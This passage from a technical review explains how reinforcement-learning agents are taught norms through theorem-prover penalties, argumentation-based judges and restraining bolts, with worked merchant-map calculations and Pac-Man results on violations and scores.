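1. Keep the actions with the best long-run violation value, Q_N.
2. Of these, keep the actions that commit the fewest violations now.
3. Of these, take the action with the highest task value.

Under attack, the merchant commits two violations if it fights and one if it unloads its goods, so after retraining it unloaded them. It otherwise took the same route as before. The extra stage adds no prover runs, because a single run gives both the flag and the count.

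The order of the stages matters because an agent that minimised immediate violations first could take a step that breaks no norm now but forces several violations later. However, the long-run value only reflects whether each step breaks any norm, so the number of violations only breaks ties. With γ = 0.9, one step that breaks two norms is worth −1, while two successive steps that break one norm each are worth −1 − 0.9 = −1.9. The agent would therefore prefer fighting in one dangerous cell to walking peacefully through two. Making the penalty proportional to the number of violations would remove this bias, but Neufeld warns that graded penalties bring back the problem of choosing their sizes. Later work with restraining bolts derives penalties from a ranking of the norms.

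Counting leaves some questions about conflicts between norms unresolved. Suppose a parent must observe the speed limit but ought to break it to get a dying child to hospital. The higher-ranked duty defeats the speed limit, so the prover finds no violation and an agent in the parent's position receives no penalty. That seems right if the emergency was outside the agent's control. If the agent caused the conflict, a designer might want to penalize it so that it learns to avoid such situations. Neufeld leaves open how to distinguish the two cases.

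### Violations far in the future

Like the task value, the violation value discounts later steps. With γ = 0.9, a violation 20 steps away counts 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, times as much as one now. An agent that gives strict priority to the norms would therefore choose eight violations about 20 steps away over one now. The proof that Neufeld's policy minimises expected violations applies to this discounted count, not to the actual number of violations.

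The discount also affects one of the method's best results. On the map with four dangerous areas, the merchant deliberately enters the second area to avoid two later violations. If those violations came one step apart, an agent with γ = 0.9 would choose the worse route whenever the first was more than six steps away.

Because the tables are separate, the norm table can have its own discount factor. Alcaraz recommends setting it to 1 for tasks that are certain to end, so that distant but inevitable violations keep their full weight. However, only one discount factor, 0.99, is listed for the taxi experiments described below. With that factor, a violation at the end of a 60-step episode gets 0.55 of its full weight.

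### Replacing the prover with a table

Running a theorem prover after every training move is slow, so the agent instead looks up violation counts in the precomputed table described earlier, which Neufeld calls a normative filter. It uses the table both when learning from penalties and when removing forbidden moves during play.

For the merchant, training with the filter took about 99.5 per cent less time than training with the prover, and after roughly 330 episodes the time saved matched the time spent building the filter. For a larger norm base with 20 relevant labels and eight actions, the prover would have to judge 2²⁰ × 8, or about 8.4 million, combinations, which would take over two hours at one millisecond each. Leaving out the many combinations that never occur, such as those in which a cell is both a market and a dangerous area, would shorten this time.

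A trained agent does not need the prover, but its values do not show which norm an action breaks. Neufeld suggests running the prover again whenever the agent chooses an action with a violation count above zero, and saving a report. If the norms are wrong, the agent has to train again from scratch, unlike one that relies on the original supervisor.

### Advisors that argue about exceptions

Neufeld's norm base requires the norms and their exceptions to be settled in advance. Alcaraz's system, π-NoCCHIO, allows several parties to disagree. Each party, such as a taxi company or the police, has a software model called an avatar, which contains arguments and a list of which arguments attack which others. After each of the agent's actions, a component called the judge combines the avatars' arguments.

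Suppose a taxi has stopped on the road next to an almost empty car park, although a norm forbids stopping there. The judge proceeds as follows:

1. It extracts facts from the state, such as "stopped", "on the road" and "parking nearby".
2. It collects the arguments that these facts support. The company argues that the vehicle is a taxi, which attacks the norm. The police argue that there is a parking space nearby, which attacks the company's exception.
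3. It accepts every argument that nobody attacks, rejects the arguments that these attack, and repeats the process with what remains. The parking argument stands, the taxi exception falls, and the norm applies again.
4. It returns −1, because the norm applies and the taxi has broken it. If the exception had survived, it would have returned 0.

The judge does this for each norm and adds up the results, and the agent learns from the total in a second table like Neufeld's. Breaking two norms therefore brings twice the penalty of breaking one, so the long-run value reflects the number of violations at each step as well as the number of steps. After training, the avatars can be removed, which keeps each party's reasoning private, and reconnected if investigators need to examine an accident.

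Alcaraz tested the system in the taxi game, on a 10-by-10 grid. Three norms forbid the taxi from driving on the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road, with exceptions to the last two. The taxi can collect a passenger on the road or at a parking spot, but it loses 5 points if it uses the parking spot. Training lasted 2 million steps, and Alcaraz then observed a run of each final policy.

In the basic version, violations fell quickly during training, and the final policy scored 77 of the 79 points possible without a violation. The taxi lost the other two points because it perceives time only in blocks of five steps and could not tell exactly when an exception was about to begin. In the second version, which has no time penalty while the taxi is empty, the taxi reached the maximum of 140.5 without a violation. Its reward fell at first as it learned not to pick up the passenger on the road,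 then rose again once it found the one at the parking spot.

That second policy also shows a weakness of counting violations. The taxi waited until evening to pick up its passenger because an exception for late journeys would then allow it to speed. Alcaraz calls this norm avoidance. The violation count is zero, although the taxi created the circumstances that excused its speeding.

In a third version, the speed limit had a 10 per cent chance of applying despite an exception, to imitate a human operator who overrides the avatars. The taxi still learned to comply. In the fourth, a short cut crossed a pavement cell. An agent with a tolerance margin of 1 took the short cut, committing one violation, and earned more than the strict agent, which did not take it.

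These results show that an agent can learn norms whose exceptions depend on competing arguments. They do not measure how many violations π-NoCCHIO prevents, because Alcaraz tested two norm-aware agents without a norm-blind taxi for comparison.

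## Attaching penalties to violations over time

Neufeld's prover assesses one step at a time, so it cannot teach a merchant to reach the market before sunset. A restraining bolt, named after the device that restricts robots' actions in *Star Wars*, can teach this. It attaches a score to a temporal formula and gives the agent a record of how far the formula has progressed. The original bolt rewards the agent for satisfying the formula. With norms, these rewards can teach the agent to waste time, so later versions penalise violations instead.

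### Rewards for satisfying a formula

*Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2018) presents the bolt as a design for cases in which an agent and the authority imposing rules on it observe different things. In one example, a robot serves guests at a cocktail party. It perceives its own position and the locations of people, drinks and snacks, and earns a reward for each delivery. It learns from this reward alone to take one item to any guest by the shortest path. The authority wants every guest to get exactly one drink and one snack, and no minor to get alcohol, but the robot cannot tell guests apart or remember whom it has served.

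The bolt has its own labels, such as each guest's age and what they have received, and a list of temporal formulas, each with a reward. An automaton tracks each formula. After every action:

1. The bolt reads its labels and moves each automaton to its next state.
2. For each formula that is true of the history so far, it adds the reward to the robot's task reward.
3. It passes the automaton states, but not the labels, to the robot.
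4. The robot updates the table entry for its own state, the automaton states and the action it took.

The third step gives the robot a memory in the form of the automaton states. Its view of the room may be the same before and after a guest gets a drink, so without these states it would have to act the same way both times.

De Giacomo and colleagues proved that an agent can find the best policy for the combined rewards by ordinary learning on these enlarged states. However, one step of the proof holds only if the hidden labels do not help predict what happens next once the agent knows its own state and the automaton states. For example, if different guests came to each party and only the bolt could see their ages, the robot could not know in advance whom to refuse alcohol. In the experiment, the guests sat in fixed places, so a guest's place could identify them.

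In another experiment, two agents played Breakout, a game in which a paddle bounces a ball at rows of bricks. The formula required them to clear the columns from left to right. The agents observed only the paddle and the ball, while the bolt observed the bricks. One agent could only move the paddle and the other could also shoot, but both learned to follow the order using the same bolt. De Giacomo and colleagues set the training time for each problem long enough to ensure that the agent always learned a policy consistent with the formula. The experiments therefore show that the method can work, but not how often it fails. The theorem does not guarantee compliance either. The best policy for the combined rewards may still break a rule, either because breaking it earns more reward or because the rule is impossible to follow.

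### The merchant that would rather be robbed

The formulas in these experiments describe goals to achieve, but most norms are conditions that must hold continuously. An agent rewarded for complying with such norms can gain by prolonging the episode. AIhub gives the example of a car that must stop for pedestrians at a crossing and could collect rewards by staying on an empty road.

In 2024, Neufeld and colleagues showed that adjusting the reward may not solve this problem. They used the small merchant map described earlier, with a ban on extracting wood. Its compliance formula is □(tree → ¬extract), and the merchant earns r points for every step that complies. It starts in a dangerous cell, under attack, and they compared three policies:

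- The merchant fights its way out, extracts only ore and delivers it.
- It does the same but also extracts wood.
- It stays in the dangerous cell and keeps trying to escape, which never works. After 15 attempts, its injuries end the episode and cost it 50 points.

The policies have these values:

V(ore only) = 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹)

V(ore and wood) = 50γ² + 50γ⁴ + 200γ¹⁰ + r(1 + γ + … + γ⁹) − rγ⁴

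V(stay) = r(1 + γ + … + γ¹⁴) − 50γ¹⁵

The term −rγ⁴ is the reward that the merchant forgoes at the step when it extracts wood. For the merchant to leave the tree alone, the first value must exceed the second:

rγ⁴ > 50γ⁴ + 100γ¹⁰, so r > 50 + 100γ⁶

With γ = 0.9, r must be above 103.14. For the merchant to leave the dangerous cell, the first value must also exceed the third. Staying earns the compliance reward for five more steps, so the condition is

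r(γ¹⁰ + γ¹¹ + γ¹² + γ¹³ + γ¹⁴) < 50γ² + 100γ¹⁰ + 50γ¹⁵

or 1.428r < 85.66, which requires r to be below 59.99. No number is both above 103.14 and below 59.99. With a reward below about 73.6, the merchant's best choice is to take the wood, and with a higher one it is to stay with the bandits.

A lower discount factor can make the two conditions compatible. With γ = 0.8, any reward between 76.2 and 123.3 satisfies both. But Neufeld and colleagues point out that a designer may already have tuned γ to help the agent learn its main task. With γ = 0.8, 100 points at the market ten steps away are worth only 11 at the start.

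The calculation also assumes that the merchant loses only one step's reward for extracting wood. Under the original bolt, a formula of the form "always p" stays false after its first failure, so the merchant would also lose the reward for every later step. A reward above 22.0 would then be enough to protect the tree, and a reward of 40 would satisfy both conditions. The merchant would still waste time, because it could make a few useless escape attempts before fighting its way out. Delaying by one step adds rγ¹⁰ to the compliance rewards and reduces the value of the delivery by a tenth, or 7.54 points, so delaying increases its total return whenever r is above 21.6. Since protecting the tree requires r to be above 22.0, no reward produces prompt, compliant delivery under the original bolt either, although the two limits are close.

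Another option in De Giacomo and colleagues' framework is to give the reward once, at the end of the episode. Waiting would then reduce the reward because of discounting. On this map, a final reward above about 194 points would make delivering only ore the best policy. However, one violation would forfeit the whole reward, so the pacifist merchant would then have no reason to avoid the second dangerous area, as with an automaton that never resets.

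### Charging for violations

Neufeld and colleagues keep the bolt's automata but attach them to violation specifications with negative rewards. They call the result a normative restraining bolt. At each step, the agent now learns from

task reward − the penalties for all norms violated at that step

so a step on which no norm applies earns nothing extra. The idea follows the logician Alan Ross Anderson, who in 1958 analysed an obligation as something whose violation necessarily brings a sanction.

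On the small map, the violation specification is ◇(tree ∧ extract). Delivering only ore is now worth 75.37, and staying with the bandits is worth −50γ¹⁵, or −10.29. Neither depends on the penalty. Taking the wood as well is worth 143.04 − 0.6561r, which falls below 75.37 when r exceeds 103.14. This is the same lower limit as before, because both schemes make the forbidden step r points worse than a compliant one. But now there is no upper limit, so any larger penalty also works. The table shows the policies' values with γ = 0.9:

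| Policy | Task reward only | Reward of 50 | Reward of 110 | Penalty of 110 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deliver ore only | 75 | 401 | 792 | 75 |
| Deliver ore and wood | 143 | 436 | 787 | 71 |
| Stay with the bandits | −10 | 387 | 863 | −10 |

Only in the last column does the compliant delivery have the highest value.

A penalty removes the reward for wasting time, but it can't make an agent attempt a task that requires a violation. If the trip to the market earns T points and entering danger carries a penalty of b, the merchant stays at home once b exceeds T. This is why a ban on entering danger, on its own, leaves the merchant circling near its home.

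Penalties also work poorly if the agent can't tell what triggers them. Li and colleagues tested agents that had to infer an unstated norm. With one type of network, adding penalties for violations and collisions cut the share of episodes in which the agents completed the task from 100 to 10.7 per cent, while the share completed without a violation rose only from 6.7 to 8.0 per cent. With another type, the first share fell from 98.3 to 16.0 per cent and the second rose only from 8.7 to 12.7 per cent.

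Giving each norm its own penalty also lets the bolt handle contrary-to-duty obligations. A single formula combining the pacifist merchant's norms would stay false once the merchant entered danger, whether it then fought or unloaded. With separate penalties, the merchant receives a penalty for being in danger and another if it fails to unload.

### What the merchant learned

Neufeld and colleagues tested normative restraining bolts on three of the merchant's norm bases, training for 5,000 episodes each time:

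| Norm base | Penalties | Learned path |
|---|---|---|
| Pacifist | 5 for being in danger; 120 for not unloading under attack | Enters the first dangerous area, unloads when attacked, and goes round the second |
| Environmentally friendly | 100 for extracting wood, refunded if the merchant carries none | Extracts wood once |
| Early | 50 for missing the sunset deadline | Takes a shorter, less profitable route and arrives by sunset |

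The merchant behaved as intended in all three cases. The pacifist merchant gave up the resources beyond the second dangerous area, and the early merchant gave up some of its profit. The environmentally friendly merchant still took the one piece of wood that the exception to the ban allowed.

These results are learned trajectories, one drawn for each norm base, rather than violation rates over many runs. Neufeld and colleagues don't report how many times they trained each merchant, how often training produced a different route, or how many violations occurred along the way. The routes show that the penalties can produce the intended behaviour on this map, but not how much a bolt reduces violations on average.

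The penalties came from trial and error, which makes the success less impressive, because someone who adjusts them until the merchant takes the right route must already know that route. Tuning penalties this way is easy with three norm bases on a small map, but it is harder when norms conflict, because changing one penalty can undo the effect of another.

### Deriving penalties from a ranking

In 2025, Neufeld and colleagues replaced trial and error with a calculation. In an ordered normative restraining bolt, the designer ranks the norms and an algorithm works out the penalties. Each norm is a separate objective with its own table of values, in which a violation counts as −1. The agent chooses the action with the highest weighted sum

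Q(s, a) + r₁Q₁(s, a) + r₂Q₂(s, a) + …

where Q is the task table, Q₁ and Q₂ are the tables for the norms, and r₁ and r₂ are the penalties.

The ranking determines which policy the agent should learn. Of all possible policies, the algorithm keeps those with the lowest expected discounted count of violations of the top norm. From these it keeps those with the lowest count for the second norm, and so on. The task reward matters only among the policies that remain. To find penalties that produce such a policy, the algorithm works as follows:

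1. It extends the merchant's states with the automaton states for every norm.
2. It uses convex hull value iteration, as Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues do, to compute the convex hull, the policies that are best for at least one set of penalties.
3. It picks the policy on the hull that the ranking favours.
4. It finds the smallest total penalty, r₁ + r₂ + …, for which this policy's weighted value beats that of every other policy on the hull by at least a small margin ε.

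The small map gives a simple example. With only the wood ban, delivering ore alone has a violation count of 0 and a task value of 75.37. Taking the wood as well has a discounted count of 0.6561, since the violation happens at step 4, and a task value of 143.04. Staying with the bandits is not on the hull, because it has the same violation count as delivering ore and a lower task value. Step 4 therefore has one condition:

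75.37 ≥ 143.04 − 0.6561r + ε

The smallest solution is just above 103.14, the limit found earlier by comparing the policies directly. The margin is needed because the two policies tie at exactly 103.14, so the agent might take the wood.

For the pacifist norm base, the algorithm found penalties of 2.9 for being in danger and 67.7 for not unloading. The merchant took the same kind of route as before, so the original penalties of 5 and 120 were a little under twice as large as necessary. Larger penalties do no harm here because these norms do not conflict.

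The calculation requires more information than the learning does, because value iteration normally needs the transition probabilities. By the third step, the algorithm has also found the values of the policy the merchant is about to learn, so it has in effect already solved the problem. The approach makes most sense when a designer has a good model or simulator and wants to know what penalties would be enough.

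### What the minimal-violation theorem guarantees

Neufeld and colleagues call a policy maximally compliant if, from every state, it does as well as possible on every norm's objective at once. The calculation allows them to prove that any such policy minimises the expected discounted number of violations of each norm, which trial and error could not establish.

The proof is short. Let vₜ be 1 if the agent violates a norm at step t and 0 otherwise. That norm's objective pays −1 for each violation, so its value from a given state is

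−(expected value of v₀ + γv₁ + γ²v₂ + …)

The bracket contains the discounted violation count. Maximizing the negative of this count minimizes it, so the policy with the highest value has the lowest count.

The theorem doesn't prove that a maximally compliant policy exists. To guarantee one, Neufeld and colleagues assume that every state has at least one action that is optimal for all the norms, so an agent that always takes such an action does as well as possible on each norm. The assumption fails in a dilemma, such as when the merchant is next to the first dangerous area with little time left before sunset. Entering the area is then the best action under the deadline but the worst under the danger ban.

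Ranking the norms makes this assumption unnecessary. At least one policy always has the lowest count for the top norm, and among the policies tied at that count, at least one has the lowest count for the second. Repeating this argument down the ranking shows that some policy always respects it. By a final theorem, any policy that maximises the merchant's total reward under the derived penalties respects the ranking.

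The guarantee therefore covers the optimal policy for the penalised reward, which a merchant that stops training too early may not have found. The labels must also be correct, since an unlabelled violation incurs no penalty. The theorem concerns the discounted count of violations, as in norm-guided learning, so it allows an agent to avoid one violation now by committing several much later.

The theorem requires the favoured policy to outperform the others from every state, but the implementation compares policies only from the merchant's starting cell, to keep the number of conditions manageable. This is enough for ordinary trips, but the penalties could be too small if the merchant started elsewhere or strayed from its route.

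### Danger once, but not twice

The most demanding test used the norm base in which the sunset deadline outranks the danger ban. The merchant can't avoid the first dangerous area, and the most profitable route passes through a second. After 10,000 training episodes, the merchant entered the first dangerous area, went round the second and arrived on time. It broke the danger ban once, because meeting the deadline required it, but did not break it again for profit.

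The penalties were 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for being in danger, so the norm with the higher priority had the smaller penalty. This is possible because the task reward also draws the merchant to the market. Ignoring discounting, suppose the trip earns T points and costs one danger penalty b, while staying at home costs the deadline penalty a. The merchant leaves if

T − b > −a, or a > b − T

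so a can be much smaller than b when the trip is profitable. The danger penalty gets no such help, because it has to outweigh the extra resources beyond the second area. The size of a derived penalty thus reflects how strongly the task tempts the agent to break a norm, and a reader can't infer the ranking from it.

Like the earlier merchant results, this result comes from a single route. Neufeld and colleagues also plot average rewards during training, but they do not report violation counts from repeated training runs or compare the ordered bolt with a norm-blind merchant trained for the same number of episodes.

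### Switching a norm off

Since each norm has its own table, an experimenter can suspend a norm without retraining the merchant by setting the norm's penalty to zero when the agent chooses an action. If the remaining penalties need adjusting, the algorithm repeats only its last step, which takes much less computation than finding the hull.

Neufeld and colleagues tested this with the ban on extracting wood and an exception, which took effect after 15 time steps, for a merchant that has no wood. The merchant passed the first tree without touching it, extracted wood from the second once the exception applied, and then left the other trees alone. The penalty and the refund were both 88.1 points.

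The theorem does not guarantee good behaviour after a change of this kind. In Neufeld and colleagues' formula, the tables hold the values of a policy learned under the original norms. If the tables are accurate, choosing actions from them with new penalties gives a policy that is at least as good as the old one under the new norms, but it may not be the best. If a profitable detour requires two steps that used to be forbidden, for example, the value of the first step is what the agent would gain by taking it and then returning to its old policy, which avoids the second. The detour may therefore look worthless even after the ban is lifted. The wood exception avoids this problem because extracting a single piece is profitable on its own.

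### The cost of a strict ranking

Computing the penalties for the merchant's two conflicting norms took about two and a half hours on one processor core and used up to 256 GB of memory. The other two sets of penalties needed only a computer with 16 GB. The merchant's map is tiny by the standards of modern reinforcement learning, but each norm's automaton multiplies the number of states, and the number of policies on the hull can grow exponentially with that number. With four actions and 100 states, there are 4¹⁰⁰ possible policies, or more than 10⁶⁰. The hull usually contains far fewer, but it isn't guaranteed to be small.

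Strict ranking also has a problem that faster computers would not solve. In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues described a self-driving car whose highest-ranked norm is to avoid collisions. Every journey carries some risk of a collision, so a strict ranking keeps the car in the garage, however small the risk and however important the journey. The merchant never faced this problem because its environment is deterministic.

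Penalties derived from a strict ranking would have the same problem. If a journey is worth 10 points and has a one-in-a-million chance of a collision, the penalty must exceed 10 million points to make staying in the garage the better choice. A safer car would need an even larger penalty to keep it parked. With a penalty of 100,000 points, the expected penalty for the journey would be 0.1 points and the car would drive. When outcomes depend on chance, a penalty chosen by hand can therefore produce more sensible behaviour than one derived from a strict ranking.

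*Built to Behave* (Tulcan, 2026), a thesis that compares the different bolts, relaxes the ranking by treating norms as expressions of human values. An agent can then violate a norm when the values behind it justify doing so, including in circumstances that the norms do not anticipate. Neufeld and colleagues instead search for penalties that balance the norms and the task well overall. On the merchant's map, their search found different penalties from the exact calculation but led to the same policy.

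## Results with deep neural networks

Designers can use restraining bolts in games too large for a table of values if they search for penalties instead of calculating them. *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL*, a 2026 Pac-Man study by Neufeld and colleagues, combined the bolts with neural networks. It is the most complete direct comparison of norm-blind and norm-aware agents in this literature, with two learning algorithms, six norm bases and an unguided baseline. Each result is an average over 200,000 games, 10,000 from each of 20 trained policies.

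### The maze and the norms

The maze measures 5 by 18 cells and holds 55 food pellets, two power pellets and two ghosts that move at random. Points work as in the larger maze, so the highest possible score is

55 × 10 + 500 + 4 × 200 − 55 = 1,795

where the last term is the cost of the 55 moves that Pac-Man needs, at the very least, to eat all the food.

The six norm bases combine four norms:

- The vegan norm forbids Pac-Man to eat any ghost.
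- A permission allows it to eat blue ghosts. Together with the vegan norm, this makes the vegetarian norm base.
- The hungry norm obliges it to eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- The stopping duty obliges it to stand still for a turn after eating a ghost.

Neufeld and colleagues tested the vegan, vegetarian and hungry norm bases separately. They then added the hungry norm to each of the other two, and finally added the stopping duty to the hungry vegan norm base.

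The hungry deadline is a score of 100, which Pac-Man reaches early, after about a dozen food pellets, because each pellet adds a net 9 points after the deduction for the move. Norm-blind agents miss this deadline in 65 to 73 per cent of games, although they go on to eat nearly all the ghosts they can. Because the deadline is a score, Pac-Man can postpone it by walking through empty cells, which loses a point per move.

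### Two ways of training a network

Unlike a table, a neural network can estimate the value of states the agent has never encountered. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates the value of each action from a description of the state, and learns from random samples of the agent's stored past moves. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) instead learns the probability of taking each action, raises it for actions that turn out better than expected, and limits how far a single update can change it.

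The network receives 83 numbers describing the game state, such as the ghosts' locations and the score, plus one input for each state of each norm's automaton, which is 1 if the automaton is in that state and 0 otherwise. Networks therefore handle extra norms much better than tables do. Three automata with three states each could make a table 27 times larger, but they add only nine inputs to a network.

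Standard software for deep reinforcement learning does not support separate values for each norm, so Neufeld and colleagues went back to a single reward, the task reward minus the penalties. As a result, an experimenter can no longer switch off a norm after training by setting its penalty to zero, as the ordered bolt allowed.

Twelve trials per norm base, with penalties set by hand, were used to decide how long to train the agents. DQN did slightly better than PPO on the vegan and vegetarian norm bases, and 2.5 million steps were enough for the vegan one. PPO learned the hungry norm in half the steps that DQN needed. PPO also did much better than DQN when the hungry and vegan norms conflicted, though it needed 20 million steps.

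### How the search grades a policy

The search for penalties has four steps:

1. Choose a penalty between 50 and 5,000 points for each norm.
2. Train five policies with these penalties and have each play 1,000 games.
3. Grade the average behaviour with a single number, ζ.
4. Use the grades so far to choose more promising penalties, and repeat until there have been 100 trials.

The grade adds up how well the agent did at the task and how well it complied with each norm:

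ζ = score / 1,795 + the sum over all norms of bʷ × (maximum violations − actual violations) / maximum violations

Here w is the rank of the norm, with higher numbers for more important norms. Two norms may share a rank. The number b sets how strictly the ranking applies. Because b affects only the grade, the agent never encounters it during training.

In the hungry vegetarian norm base, the deadline has rank 2 and the ban on orange ghosts has rank 1. With b = 10, perfect compliance with the deadline is worth 100, perfect compliance with the ban 10, and the highest possible score 1. Pac-Man can eat at most two orange ghosts per game, so eating one more in every game lowers the grade by 5, as much as missing the deadline in an extra 5 per cent of games. With b = 100, one more orange ghost per game would lower the grade as much as missing the deadline in an extra 0.5 per cent of games.

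If b is large enough, the highest-graded policy is the one a strict ranking would choose. Neufeld and colleagues used a smaller value, 10, so that a large improvement on a less important norm could outweigh a slight decline on a more important one. For example, a self-driving car graded this way could leave the garage despite a tiny risk of collision.

They also regraded the trials for the hungry vegetarian norm base with other values of b. At higher values, the agent missed slightly fewer deadlines but ate many more orange ghosts, which raised its score. Their plot marks b = 6.92, 11.5 and 61, apparently the values at which a different set of penalties becomes the best. If so, setting b to 12 instead of 10 would have changed the result of the search. The designer still has to judge priorities, but a number such as b is easier to discuss than a penalty in points.

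For the vegan norm, the search selected a penalty of 1,637 points, about eight times the value of a ghost. A penalty just above 200 would make eating a ghost unprofitable, but the agent would have little reason to avoid eating one by accident. With a penalty of 210, eating a ghost loses 10 points overall, so Pac-Man would never go more than ten steps out of its way to avoid one. With a penalty of 1,637, eating a ghost loses 1,437 points, so a ten-step detour is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of eating one by more than 0.7 percentage points. As the penalty rose, violations and the score both fell until they levelled off.

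Training one policy for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one processor core, so a search of 100 trials with five policies each takes about 2,500 hours. The exact calculation for the merchant's conflicting norms took a thousandth of that time, but an exact calculation would be infeasible for Pac-Man. Neufeld and colleagues expect larger norm bases to need only modestly more trials, but they have not tested this on more than three norms.

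### Violations with and without norms

Neufeld and colleagues ran each search with one algorithm, usually the one that did better in early trials, and then reused the penalties with the other algorithm. The table marks the algorithm used in the search as "tuned". "Forbidden ghosts" means all ghosts under the vegan norm and orange ghosts under the vegetarian one.

| Norm base | Agent | Forbidden ghosts eaten per game | Deadlines missed per game | Games won | Average score |
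|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 3.71 (orange only: 1.85) | 0.65 | 84% | 1,490 |
| None | PPO | 3.64 (orange only: 1.82) | 0.73 | 85% | 1,498 |
| Vegan | DQN, tuned | 0.0089 | – | 93% | 869 |
| Vegan | PPO | 0.0048 | – | 89% | 839 |
| Vegetarian | DQN, tuned | 0.053 | – | 90% | 1,214 |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 0.024 | – | 88% | 963 |
| Hungry | DQN | – | 0.12 | 82% | 1,438 |
| Hungry | PPO, tuned | – | 0.056 | 83% | 1,441 |
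| Hungry vegan | DQN | 0.093 | 0.41 | 18% | 44 |
| Hungry vegan | PPO, tuned | 1.03 | 0.036 | 82% | 909 |
| Hungry vegetarian | DQN, tuned | 0.21 | 0.17 | 89% | 1,223 |
| Hungry vegetarian | PPO | 0.40 | 0.048 | 86% | 1,194 |
| Hungry vegan, with stopping duty | DQN | 0.86 | 0.12 | 77% | 856 |
| Hungry vegan, with stopping duty | PPO, tuned | 1.10 | 0.033 | 90% | 1,030 |

The vegan norm gives the clearest result. Violations fell by more than 99.7 per cent with both algorithms, to about one ghost in 112 games for DQN and one in 208 for PPO. The norm-blind agents trained for longer, but this can't explain the difference. Even if a norm-blind agent with less training ate only one ghost per game, the reduction would exceed 99 per cent.

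Under the vegetarian norm base, DQN learned to treat the two ghosts differently. It ate 97 per cent fewer orange ghosts than the baseline but slightly more blue ones (1.90 per game, compared with 1.85). PPO ate fewer orange ghosts than DQN, but it also ate only 0.73 blue ones per game, so it partly complied by avoiding ghosts in general.

Neufeld and colleagues think their choice of features made it hard for PPO to tell the ghosts apart. But DQN used the same features, and under the hungry vegetarian norm base PPO itself ate 1.79 blue ghosts and only 0.40 orange ones per game, so the features contain enough information to distinguish the colours. PPO may instead have been too cautious because the search had tuned the vegetarian penalties for DQN.

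The method also works for the hungry norm, a duty to eat a ghost by a deadline. Missed deadlines fell by 92 per cent with PPO and 81 per cent with DQN. This norm agrees with the ghost-eating task and only requires Pac-Man to eat one sooner.

The hungry and vegan norms conflict, so Pac-Man must break one of them in any game that reaches 100 points. The hungry norm has priority, so the ideal agent would eat exactly one ghost, before the deadline. PPO came close to this, missing the deadline in 3.6 per cent of games and eating 1.03 ghosts per game, for a total of about 1.07 violations. The norm-blind PPO agent violated the same two norms 4.37 times per game. If one violation per game is unavoidable, the avoidable ones fell from about 3.37 to 0.07. PPO ate more than one ghost in 5.6 per cent of games, and in 1.6 per cent it ate a ghost after missing the deadline. DQN ate fewer ghosts under these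 norms, but it won only 18 per cent of its games.

With the stopping duty added, agents trained with either algorithm almost always stood still after eating a ghost, whereas the norm-blind agents failed to do so about 93 per cent of the time. DQN's win rate was 77 per cent with this duty and 18 per cent without it. An additional obligation should not make the game easier to win. A separate search set the penalties for each norm base, so a better set of penalties is the more likely cause.

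The hungry vegetarian norm base contains no real conflict, because Pac-Man can meet the deadline by eating a blue ghost, but both agents still ate some orange ones. Neufeld and colleagues also tried an alternative set of penalties. With these, DQN missed the deadline in 7.8 per cent of games instead of 17 and ate an average of 0.05 orange ghosts instead of 0.21. With b = 10, this raises DQN's grade from about 92.4 to 102.6 out of 111. The search therefore did not select the best penalties, perhaps because an average over five policies is too noisy to identify them.

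### What compliance costs

PPO's average score fell from 1,498 to 839 under the vegan norm, or by 44 per cent. This makes compliance look very expensive, but forbidden ghosts account for up to 800 of the 1,795 possible points. A Pac-Man that obeys the norm can earn at most 995. A fairer measure divides each agent's score by the highest score its norms permit:

| Norm base | Agent | Highest permitted score | Average score | Share earned |
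|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | DQN | 1,795 | 1,490 | 83% |
| None | PPO | 1,795 | 1,498 | 83% |
| Vegan | DQN | 995 | 869 | 87% |
| Vegan | PPO | 995 | 839 | 84% |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 1,395 | 1,214 | 87% |
| Vegetarian | PPO | 1,395 | 963 | 69% |
| Hungry | PPO | 1,795 | 1,441 | 80% |
| Hungry vegan | PPO | 1,195 | 909 | 76% |

For the hungry vegan norm base, the permitted score includes the one ghost that Pac-Man has to eat. All the shares are slightly too low because no agent can clear the maze without crossing an empty cell.

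The vegan agents earned at least as large a share of the available points as the norm-blind ones because they scored more from everything other than ghosts. The norm-blind PPO agent earned about 729 points per game from ghosts and 770 from everything else, while the vegan one earned 838 from everything else. For DQN, the non-ghost score rose from 748 to 867. Most of the gain comes from winning more often, since a win adds 500 points and a loss subtracts 500. The rest probably comes from moves the agents no longer used to chase ghosts. The vegan norm thus removed the points from ghosts, as intended, without otherwise harming the agents' play.

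Under other norms, PPO did lose points that it was permitted to earn. Its caution around blue ghosts under the vegetarian norm base lost it about 250 permitted points per game. The hungry norm lowered PPO's score by 57 even though it forbids nothing that earns points, presumably because Pac-Man had to go to a power pellet sooner than it otherwise would have. Under the hungry vegan norm base, PPO won fewer games than the baseline and earned a smaller share of the permitted points.

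### Learning from images

In a second set of experiments, the agent received pictures of the game instead of the 83 features. Neufeld and colleagues converted the images to greyscale, shrank them to a third of their height and width, and gave the network two consecutive frames so that it could detect motion. Layers designed for image processing extracted features from the frames, and the network combined these with the automaton states. The published results all come from DQN:

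| Norm base | Violations per game without norms | Violations per game with norms | Games won with norms | Average score with norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 3.65 | 0.0009 | 88% | 837 |
| Vegetarian | 1.82 | 0.10 | 90% | 1,176 |
| Hungry | 0.71 | 0.14 | 65% | 1,260 |

The agent learned all three norm bases. Its vegan count, about one ghost in 1,100 games, is lower than with the hand-chosen features. Its vegetarian count is about twice as high as with the features. Neufeld and colleagues attribute this to the colours of scared ghosts, which are very pale orange or pale blue. Converting the images to greyscale must have made the ghosts harder to tell apart, because they then differ only in brightness.

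The hungry agents missed about as many deadlines as the DQN agents that used features but won far fewer games. In the best trial, the agent missed 7.4 per cent of deadlines and won 86 per cent of its games. Neufeld and colleagues take this as evidence that learning from images can match learning from features, but a designer should not expect a single training run to do as well as the best trial.

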